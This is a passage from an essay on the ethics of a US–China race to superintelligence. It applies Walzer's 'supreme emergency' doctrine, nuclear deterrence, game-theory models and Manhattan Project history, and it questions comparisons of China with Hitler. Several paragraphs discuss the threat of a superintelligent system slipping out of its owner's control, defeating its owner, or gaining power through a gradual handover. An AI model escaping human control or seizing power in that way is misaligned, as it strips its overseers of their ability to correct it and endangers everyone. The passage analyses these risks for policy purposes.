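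Sandin concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine extends to this case, since a virus can end a community as completely as an army can. But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. He points out that communities have always come and gone without morality disappearing. Walzer's reasoning also seems to permit a small community with no other way to survive to kill far more people than it has members, as long as the deaths are spread so widely that no other community dies out, which is hard to accept.

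Yitzhak Benbaji would reject the extension, because a virus, like an asteroid, dehumanizes nobody. But a German child in 1941 was no more responsible for Hitler than the farmers are for the flu. If killing her was ever permissible, it must have been because of what would otherwise happen to other people, and her rulers' wickedness mattered because it made that outcome likely. The harm reading is therefore more convincing. Malice still counts, but as evidence of what a government will do with great power. Scientists can predict what a virus will do from its biology, but to predict what a government will do, we have to ask what its leaders want.

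### An invented calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that prediction. Let H be the harm of a Nazi victory. Suppose a Nazi-like enemy is certain to seek domination over other peoples and has a 30 percent chance of achieving it. Suppose an AI-armed rival has a 5 percent chance of seeking domination and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it tries, and that its rule would be half as harmful. Multiplying the figures in each row of the table gives the expected harm.

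| Enemy (all figures invented) | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds if it tries | Harm if it succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi-like enemy | 100% | 30% | H | 0.30H |
| AI rival | 5% | 60% | 0.5H | 0.015H |
| AI rival that cannot fail | 5% | 100% | 0.5H | 0.025H |
| AI rival as harmful as the Nazis | 5% | 60% | H | 0.03H |
| AI rival that is certain to try | 100% | 60% | 0.5H | 0.30H |

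The AI rival is twice as likely to succeed as the Nazi-like enemy but would do half as much harm, so those two differences cancel out. The Nazi-like enemy still poses 20 times the danger, entirely because there is only a 5 percent chance that the AI rival tries. More power does little to close this gap, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent, and even at 100 percent the rival would pose only a twelfth of the danger that the Nazi-like enemy does.

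Supporters of the comparison can fairly reply that power also affects the chance of trying, since rulers who cannot lose have more reason to be ambitious. If the chance of trying rose to 20 percent, the expected harm would be 0.06H, a fifth of the Nazi figure, and at 50 percent it would be half. Nobody can measure the chance of trying. Beijing's stated aims and its conduct abroad suggest that it is low, but not how low.

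The other way to close the gap is to increase the harm, which has no upper limit. The lock-in argument does this by extending how long the harm lasts. Suppose a Nazi empire would have lasted 50 years and an AI dictatorship would last a thousand. If harm grows in proportion to time, the AI rival's figure rises 20-fold, from 0.015H to 0.30H.

The argument gives too little weight to the permanence of extermination. A murdered people never comes back, so the Nazi threat should get some of the extra weight too. There is also no reason to stop at a weight of 20. If permanence is weighted at 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a country's own government will try to seize permanent power gives the same 0.30H. Every country with advanced AI would then be in a supreme emergency because of its own rulers.

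Walzer would object to calculating expected harm, as well as to the numbers used. He declined to estimate the odds even for Britain in 1940. He also doubted that a nation's right to kill in an emergency is "only a matter of arithmetic", because large nations would then have greater rights than small ones. A danger must pass both of his tests, seriousness and imminence, so one that is "serious but not close" fails however serious it is. In a calculation of expected harm, a large enough disaster makes up for any improbability, so the danger would not have to be imminent.

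Such calculations are useful for other decisions. If H were 50 million deaths, 0.015H would be 750,000, and a government would be foolish not to spend heavily to reduce that risk, perhaps by restricting chip exports or guarding its laboratories better. But under the same invented numbers, there is a 97 percent chance that the rival would never dominate anyone, which makes them a very bad reason to massacre its civilians.

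### The deterrence argument

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer makes another argument about dangerous technology that suits AI much better. It appears in the chapter on nuclear deterrence, which follows his discussion of Hiroshima.

A state practises nuclear deterrence when it threatens to answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Walzer thinks the threat is immoral, because the government that makes it is prepared to kill millions of innocent people. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to making people drive carefully by tying babies to their car bumpers. Walzer replies that the babies would be traumatized, while the hostages of deterrence lead normal lives and hardly notice the danger. But he agrees with Ramsey that threatening to do something wrong is itself wrong.

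Walzer still defends the threat of nuclear retaliation, because of what nuclear weapons can do to a country that has none. In ordinary wars, an army that obeys the rules may be at a disadvantage, but it can usually compensate. Against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons, he thinks the disadvantage is "absolute" and a country's only defense is to threaten the same in return. He finds it intolerable that technology should put any nation "at the mercy of a great power" willing to menace the world.

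This argument requires only that surrender would deprive a country of values central to its existence as an independent state. It does not depend on Stalin's crimes, and Walzer says the enemy's ideology makes little difference. The requirement is much easier to meet than the nature test. A decisive advantage in AI would probably meet it, since a country without a comparable system would be at the mercy of whoever held the advantage, even if they had so far behaved well.

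Walzer writes that since 1945 "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". He therefore accepts that an emergency can exist without a uniquely evil enemy, when each side is a danger to the other. But in this kind of emergency he allows a nuclear power only to threaten to bomb cities, whereas he allows Britain to have actually bombed them when it faced Hitler. He thinks carrying out the nuclear threat after it had failed would be pure destruction, and he quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who said he would not want to retaliate even if millions of Americans had died. Walzer also rejects limited nuclear war, because he expects that it would kill too many people and would probably not stay limited. Since he considers the threat itself immoral, he argues that states must look for a way to stop making it and be willing to take risks to find one.

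On Walzer's view, greater power can make up for lesser malice, but it justifies a threat, not a massacre. Applied to AI, the argument would justify building systems as strong as a rival's and threatening to respond in kind. It is much less clear that it would justify seeking a decisive lead. Evenly matched countries are not at each other's mercy, but a decisive lead puts one at the mercy of the other, which is the situation Walzer calls intolerable.

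Beijing can use this argument as easily as Washington. In a footnote on the spread of nuclear weapons, Walzer says that each new balance of terror is morally exactly like the first. Jeremy Waldron asks whether an enemy could invoke the doctrine. Here it clearly could, because the argument does not depend on what kind of government is making the threat. Chinese officials can also quote Americans who want to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Anyone in Beijing who takes that seriously has a good reason to build a matching system.

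### Whether AI resembles the bomb

A country can deter a nuclear-armed enemy with fewer weapons than the enemy has, because a small arsenal that survives an attack can still destroy several cities. Superintelligence may be different. If whoever built it first could disarm everyone else within weeks, a rival system that arrived six months later would be too late to deter them. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence fails in such a winner-takes-all contest, and that building more chips and bigger models only brings disaster sooner.

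*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that nobody expected nuclear weapons to guarantee complete world domination, while advocates of an AI race want AI for that kind of advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after Hiroshima but could not even keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

The contest may be less sudden than this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that an AI system might be decisive if it were far ahead, say at level 30 when its rivals were at level 15, but that no single step up in level need be decisive. Getting that far ahead would be hard, because spies could steal the leading model and rivals could sabotage it. If this is right, AI resembles the bomb more closely, and a country slightly behind has less to fear.

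Another proposal is to deter states from building superintelligence rather than from using it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors want each great power to threaten to wreck any rival project that gets close. States would use covert sabotage if possible, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction. It is easier to defend morally than nuclear deterrence because it threatens data centers rather than cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time but would not last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build dangerous systems without enormous data centers. And if the projects became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, states could stop them only with missiles.

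A more basic difference is that building superintelligence could be catastrophic even if nobody ever used it as a weapon, whereas a nuclear missile does no harm while it sits in its silo. Walzer calls deterrence "a bloodless strategy", and he thinks people would not put up with it for long if it required their governments to kill millions from time to time.

### When the measure is itself dangerous

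Walzer's one limit on what a community may do in a supreme emergency is that it must not bring about an even worse disaster. Sandin points out how hard it is to be sure of this in a crisis. The scientists who built the atomic bomb calculated that it could not set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. The only worse disaster Walzer names is "the destruction of humanity itself", and many AI researchers fear that a superintelligence outside human control could cause that.

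Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But that would give rivals a strong reason to attack the leader's data centers and chip factories before the system was finished. The leader would be safe from attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how close it was to finishing, or thought they might still win. If they did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. A project that needs so much electricity and so many chips would be very hard to hide. And if the rivals thought they might still win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

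A country that got past this danger might then lose control of its own AI system, since a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The system would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control it. If the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

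This reply is strong against anyone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive, but weaker against someone who only thinks it might be. The danger of war also depends on governments being well informed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a rival might do the same if it could see a system rapidly improving itself.

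Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that learning to control AI would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual, voluntary handover of power to machines. Societies have to deal with most of these through laws and treaties, which take time. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

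### How bad losing would have to be

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would build superintelligence despite all this. American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that they will lose control of it, with human survival at stake. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it and then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage over America. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead.

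The comparison depends on whether the outcomes are equally bad. Suppose that losing control means human extinction, and that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of whatever it built. The 20 percent then splits into a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of Chinese domination. Going ahead is the better bet only if Chinese domination would be at least 44 percent as bad as extinction. Someone might believe that of a permanent Nazi empire, but it is very hard to believe of the kind of domination that China's record makes likely.

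Not everyone has thought that stopping even the Nazis would justify risking human extinction. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, later recalled the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and do not rely on it. It was also easier for an American to say than for a Pole or a Jew, for whom the Nazis intended worse than slavery, although igniting the atmosphere would have killed them too.

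Walzer took a similar view of the Cold War. He thought the slogan "Better dead than Red" was not believable, because hardly anyone could really prefer a nuclear holocaust to the spread of Soviet power. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might adopt the slogan's reasoning and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

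Brian Orend's rules for a supreme emergency would also make a crash program hard to justify. According to Sandin, Orend requires a government to use extreme measures only as a last resort, announce them publicly and appeal for international help. Sandin finds these reasonable as moral rules, but he thinks Orend is wrong to present them as rules for survival, since a desperate country might do better to keep quiet. A secret project to build superintelligence before anyone had seriously tried to negotiate would break all three rules.

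### Whether two rivals can hold back

Katzke and Futerman think that two well-informed governments would be in what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

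Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbers less favorable to racing. They start with the view of people who favor racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which a country does best to race whatever its rival does. They then lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not be decisive. Mutual restraint also scores 3, so racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint. But racing still never scores lower than holding back, and it scores higher if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their further claims that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, and that both would gain more by cooperating. They decline to say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race.

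Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when each picture is right. Let A be the value of developing human-level AI first, B the value of coming second, and c the cost that both countries bear if either of them hurries. Let x be the chance that a careful country still comes first against one that hurries, which they assume is less than half. Racing is the best choice for both countries when

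(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while its rival does not. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2 (invented numbers again), the gain is 24. If the harm from the shared danger is smaller than this gain, both countries will race. If the harm is larger, mutual restraint can last and is better for both, provided each can check what the other is doing.

In this model, comparing a rival with Nazi Germany lowers B. If B falls from 20 to almost nothing, the gain from hurrying rises from 24 to about 30. With a shared danger of 27, that change alone would make two countries certain to race when they could otherwise both hold back. An exaggerated comparison can therefore cause a race that neither side should want, even if Beijing is the one exaggerating.

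### Replies from defenders of a democratic lead

The usual reply is that if a democracy holds back, someone else will build the dangerous technology. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that attempts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, letting more reckless developers get there first. *In defense of the arms races that end arms races* holds that if a nastier race is inevitable later, it may make sense to start one now that you expect to win.

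Speed might also make war less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before human-level AI, when governments may misjudge one another, so getting through that period quickly could be safer. But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the competition is already leading developers to cut corners. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a purely selfish competitor.

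In reply, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes using part of an American lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes both that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and that it would then use its lead as he hopes. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

The defenders are right that restraint by one side could go badly. If a reckless rival were certain to build superintelligence, a more careful country might save everyone by building it first. But this argument depends on the rival being careless rather than evil, and a democracy can be careless too. Rendall and colleagues, like Transformer, see little sign that China is racing, and it would be odd for America to allow chip sales to China, as it does, if the two were in a race for survival.

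A country can also keep its lead without hurrying by making it harder for its rival to catch up. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but if export controls meant that America would probably come first even at a careful pace, it would gain much less by cutting corners on safety. It could also share its safety methods, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

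## The race against a Nazi atomic bomb and later comparisons with Hitler

The United States once raced to build a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, because it feared that the Nazis would build it first. Nazi Germany clearly passed the nature test, so the American program, the Manhattan Project, shows how such a race can go even when the enemy is as bad as people think.

### The fear of a German bomb

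Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in the winter of 1938–39. Germany started a secret uranium program a few months later. Its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, had won a Nobel Prize. After invading Norway in 1940, Germany also controlled the main plant that made heavy water, which some types of nuclear reactor need.

Many of the physicists who wanted America to build a bomb were refugees from Europe, and some had studied under the scientists they now feared. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people believed Germany might be two years ahead. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, recalled that "everyone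 was terrified that we were wrong, and the Germans were ahead of us".

General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, later said he had to assume, until he knew otherwise for certain, that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry. He thought any other assumption would have been dangerous.

### Germany drops out

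The assumption was wrong by the time Groves took over. The German army had already concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and expressed doubts that a bomb was feasible, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Speer later recalled that production would have taken at least two years even with maximum support. Germany was short of labor and raw materials, and it needed weapons sooner than that. Germany continued reactor research without ordering a bomb.

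Hitler seems to have had little to do with this decision, although people often describe it as his. Speer was reluctant to raise the subject with him, and wrote in his memoirs that nuclear fission came up only once in the 2,200 recorded points of their conferences.

The American historian Mark Walker finds that the German and American projects had achieved similar results up to the summer of 1942. Heisenberg kept his funding partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. He and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker feared that the Americans would drop atomic bombs on Germany. Physicists in both countries therefore used the other side's program to justify their own.

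The Americans built their huge factories and the Los Alamos laboratory after Germany had given up on a bomb. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain could have told them so. By the summer of 1942, British intelligence knew that the heavy water from Norway was going to only two addresses in Germany, a physics institute and a quinine factory, which suggested small experiments. But this was weak evidence, because it showed only what the Germans were doing with one material at one moment, and Speer could have changed his mind the next month.

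The Allies also tried sabotage. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy water section of the plant at Vemork and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. Walzer admires this raid because its planners chose commandos over bombers to spare Norwegian civilians, although 34 men had died in an earlier attempt. He praises soldiers for taking extra risks to protect civilians even when the threat was a possible Nazi atomic bomb.

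### How the scientists found out

In November 1944 an American intelligence team called Alsos entered Strasbourg, in eastern France, and seized the papers of German physicists working there. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

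Walzer says this discovery ended the scientists' "own supreme emergency" but not the program. He thinks Britain's emergency ended in 1942, yet the scientists' emergency lasted two years longer, presumably because an atomic bomb might have saved Hitler even when his armies were losing. This supports one part of the argument about AI, that if an enemy really is like the Nazis, the prospect of a decisive weapon can prolong an emergency after the ordinary military danger has passed.

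The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Soviets were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat stayed because he still thought the Germans might find a shortcut to a bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. The security service produced a file accusing him of spying, but he showed that it was largely invented. It then forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

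Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms of surrender. The petition never reached him, and in August the United States used the bomb on Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed the same threat as the Nazis.

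Einstein said that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb. He did not work on the bomb himself, so he was talking about his letters to Roosevelt. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the first letter was the one great mistake of his life, though he added that the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification.

### A reasonable fear and a project that outlived it

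Einstein was right to add this. In 1939, and still in early 1942, the scientists knew that Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and had started work. They also knew that the Nazi government would control any bomb that resulted. They could not know what Speer's ministry was deciding, and waiting for proof might have meant waiting until a German bomb destroyed London. Rotblat, who deeply regretted the outcome, wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

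The fear of Hitler justified starting work on a bomb to deter him, but that purpose had disappeared by the end of 1944 and could not justify finishing it. By then there were factories, careers built on the project, a nearly finished device and a second enemy. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, says the goal moved gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. Because the change was gradual, nobody had to justify the new goal on its own merits.

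Secrecy made this worse, because Rotblat could not tell his colleagues his reasons for leaving, so they never had to answer him. The scientists had great influence when they urged Roosevelt to begin, but very little when some of them wanted to restrain Truman. Anyone who helps start a race for a limited purpose should expect that others will later decide what it is for.

### How people use this history in arguments about AI

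Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, apply this history to AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). They call the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint, because no other country had a serious bomb program during the war. The project cost 0.4 percent of America's national income in 1944 and led to nuclear weapons being built earlier. The Soviet Union then stole its secrets and built a bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. They still say the scientists were "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. They advise governments to gather much better intelligence about a rival before deciding to race it, especially in AI, where a country can fake progress fairly easily.

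Their other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American air force. Based on secret estimates, he believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40.

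In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg wrote that the count of Soviet missiles nearly demolished the belief that the Soviets were pursuing "a program of world conquest like Hitler's", because they could have built many more during the few years when a surprise attack might have worked, but had chosen not to. A country's failure to race can therefore be evidence about its aims as well as its strength. China's apparent lack of a crash program for superintelligence counts slightly in its favor, though a shortage of chips could also explain it. The Soviets did build a very large missile force later in the 1960s, so such restraint may not last.

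The essayist Gwern Branwen has a different objection. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he supposes that America beats China to human-level AI by a year or two and asks, "Then what?" China would know that human-level AI was possible and would hurry to catch up. America could hack Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth and then face the rival it had feared. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew Germany had no bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann's answer was to bomb Moscow immediately, but nobody was going to do it.

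The Nazi comparison makes it harder to answer Gwern's question of what America would do with a short lead in AI. The Allies knew what winning meant against Hitler because their armies were going to occupy Germany and remove him, but nobody proposes to occupy China. People who expect a short lead to be decisive should explain what America would do with it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's offer of a deal is one of the few answers on record. Someone could reply that coming second would be worse even if coming first solved nothing, but that is only a reason not to fall far behind.

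Other people treat the Manhattan Project as a model. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop human-level AI, and the Energy Department has since called for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI race. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, object that the original drew on decades of openly shared science and on refugees from fascism, while America is now neglecting research funding and foreign talent. They criticize the method but still want America to win. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* rejects the race altogether, partly on the ground that Americans cannot "invoke the specter of an existential adversary" today. That may be true, but the article doesn't argue for it, and supporters of a race dispute it.

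Their strongest reply is that the refugees were right to race while they could not rule out a German bomb. They can argue that if it was reasonable to assume the worst about Germany in 1942, it is reasonable to assume the worst about China now.

I accept the first half of this but not the second. The scientists thought they were up to two years behind a government that was already conquering Europe, whereas American AI companies know they are some months ahead of a government that is not at war. Groves's rule of assuming the worst until someone proves otherwise was sensible against an enemy like Nazi Germany, but it would justify a race against any capable country at any time, because nobody can prove that a secret program does not exist. The scientists also did not believe they were gambling with human survival, because their calculations had persuaded most of them that the bomb would not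 ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

### Comparisons with Hitler since 1945

Governments have regularly compared their adversaries to Hitler since his death. The National Interest's *Debasing Nazism* calls Nazi Germany by far the most common analogy in arguments about national security. People usually invoke it by citing "Munich", the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Record (2008), in *Retiring Hitler and “Appeasement” from the National Security Debate*, finds that every American president since the war except Jimmy Carter had routinely used the analogy.

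When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Harry Truman thought the communists were acting just as Hitler and the Japanese had. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower asked the British to help save French Indochina from the communists, and reminded them of the failure to stop Hitler in time. Prime Minister Winston Churchill, who had opposed appeasing Hitler in the 1930s, refused.

Two years later, British and French leaders made the comparison with Hitler, and this time Eisenhower did not accept it. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. Anthony Eden, who had succeeded Churchill, told the British public that they remembered the cost of giving in to fascism. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, compared Nasser's book on the Egyptian revolution to *Mein Kampf*. Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel's help, and Eisenhower used financial pressure to make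 the British withdraw. Nasser kept the canal, ships went on using it, and he did not go on to conquer other countries as Hitler had.

The comparison with Hitler did the most damage in Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson later told the historian Doris Kearns that if he had let the communists win there, he would have been doing what Chamberlain did and giving "a big fat reward to aggression". More than 50,000 Americans and millions of Vietnamese died in the war. The communists won anyway, and most of the region did not follow Vietnam into communism.

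In 1990 George H. W. Bush compared Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait with the 1930s. Walzer dismisses this as "propaganda and nothing more", because the coalition left Saddam in power, which nobody would have done with Hitler. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, cited *Mein Kampf* when critics asked for more evidence against Iraq. The evidence turned out to be wrong, since Iraq had already destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and had no nuclear program.

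Record explains that comparisons with Hitler keep failing because few rulers share all three of his traits. Hitler was powerful, no concession could satisfy him, and no threat could deter him. Stalin was powerful, but the United States could deter him. Mao was cruel at home but militarily weak, and Saddam wanted to survive. Osama bin Laden's followers could be neither satisfied nor deterred, in Record's view, but they had no army. A Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence would have the power, but one would still have to show that nothing could satisfy or deter it, and Beijing's conduct so far suggests otherwise. However, a decisive advantage might remove the threats that deter it now.

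In the early 1960s, some Americans wanted to attack China's nuclear facilities before it could build a bomb, because they thought Mao could not be trusted with one. President Johnson decided against it. Record says China turned out to want the bomb for security and prestige, like other countries, and thinks the world was lucky that Johnson did not panic.

### Why leaders choose bad comparisons

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues that leaders use such comparisons in their own thinking as well as in public. An analogy helps a leader decide what kind of problem he faces, how much is at stake and what to do about it. It also affects his view of whether a policy will succeed, whether it is right and what could go wrong.

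Khong's main evidence comes from American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, which he studied through declassified documents and interviews with officials. Johnson and his advisers used analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. A later article, *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021), quotes a note Johnson scribbled to himself: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand."

Khong also shows that the choice of analogy explains how Johnson fought the war. Munich was a reason to fight but gave no guidance on how. The Korean War was a reason to fight too, but it also showed the danger of escalation, because China had sent in its army when American troops approached its border in 1950. Johnson rejected both withdrawal and an all-out attack, and chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war. George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought France's defeat at Dien Bien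 Phu in 1954 was a much better guide to Vietnam, and he was right, but he could not persuade his colleagues.

Leaders of Lyndon Johnson's generation had chosen their comparisons badly. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, quotes Khong's finding that leaders pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". They also reach for the events they remember best, which for this generation were the 1930s and Korea. Once they have an analogy, they tend to notice the facts that fit it and explain away the rest.

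Record (1998) gives another explanation for Vietnam in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*. He thinks Johnson was at least as worried that voters would punish him for being soft on communism. Johnson may have had both motives, since people can sincerely believe a comparison that also serves their interests. The same may be true of an AI company or a weapons maker that warns about a Chinese victory.

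Khong says "red lights should go flashing" if anyone mentions Munich during a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea. He thinks the comparison inflates the stakes and makes people too sure that force will work. He does not rule out America fighting there, but thinks it should decide on the facts of the case.

### False alarms and real ones

Comparing someone with Hitler can still be reasonable, even though the comparisons on this list were false alarms. Failing to recognize the threat from the real Hitler led to a war that killed tens of millions of people. If missing a real threat does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm (an invented ratio), it makes sense to act on a warning that has only a 1 percent chance of being true, and 99 false alarms in a row would be acceptable.

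The ratio depends on the action, though. Refusing to sell a country advanced chips does relatively little harm if the fear proves groundless. A war with a nuclear power, or a reckless race to superintelligence, could do as much harm as the disaster it is meant to prevent. If the two harms are equal, a government should act only if the warning is more likely to be true than false, and nothing in the record since 1945 supports odds that high.

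This also assumes that acting early works. In 1998 Record thought that the Czechs, with British and French help, could probably have defeated a German invasion in 1938. Ten years later he rejected the claim that Britain and France could readily have stopped Hitler before 1939. The two views don't quite contradict each other, but even an expert on Munich found it hard to say how much firmness would have achieved.

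False comparisons with Hitler have sometimes accompanied good policies. South Korea and Kuwait both deserved help against invasion, and Walzer's ordinary theory of aggression justifies that help without the comparison. The comparison strengthens the case only when a government wants to go further, for example by refusing to negotiate or by attacking before the enemy has done anything.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. By 1944 the Americans had correctly judged the German bomb program, but the historian Vince Houghton recounts that they then expected the Soviet Union to need until at least 1953 to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

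### Other comparisons for China

People who study China often prefer to compare it to the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II, a rising industrial power that traded heavily with Britain, complained of encirclement and built a large navy. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe argued that a Germany with both the strongest army and the strongest navy would endanger Britain whatever its leaders intended. Henry Kissinger worried in *On China* (2011) that Americans would come to reason about China in the same way.

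Crowe's argument rests on capability, as many warnings about Chinese AI do. It may be a good reason to build ships, but it does not show that the Kaiser was comparable to Hitler. Walzer thinks a negotiated peace was morally imaginable with the Kaiser but not with Hitler. That is true even though the Kaiser's army committed genocide against the Herero and Nama peoples in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908.

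If China resembles Wilhelmine Germany, the greatest danger is probably a war that starts over a smaller dispute and spreads through alliances, as in 1914. The sensible response would be to make clear commitments, communicate reliably in a crisis and avoid convincing the other side that time is running out. But historians disagree about the lesson of 1914. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted the war to dominate Europe, and if he was right, better communication would not have been enough to prevent it.

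Record gives a more hopeful example from the same years. Between 1896 and 1903 Britain gave way to the United States in disputes over Venezuela, Alaska and a canal through Central America, and gained an ally that later helped to save it. Britain lost nothing vital by this, but the Taiwanese would lose their democracy if Beijing were allowed to have Taiwan. The example is therefore a better guide to disputes over trade and diplomatic status than to the one over Taiwan.

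The Cold War is a precedent for deterrence, containment, arms control and patience. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who later ran Asia policy and national security for Joe Biden, argued in 2019 that containment would not work against China, but they still wanted hotlines and arms agreements like those of the Cold War. The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba and fought proxy wars with terrible loss of life, but each lived for decades with an enemy it considered evil.

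Whether AI is a race depends partly on whether the better comparison is the Second World War or the Cold War. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that it would have mattered enormously if Germany had built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, but that in the Cold War it mattered much less who came second, third or fourth.
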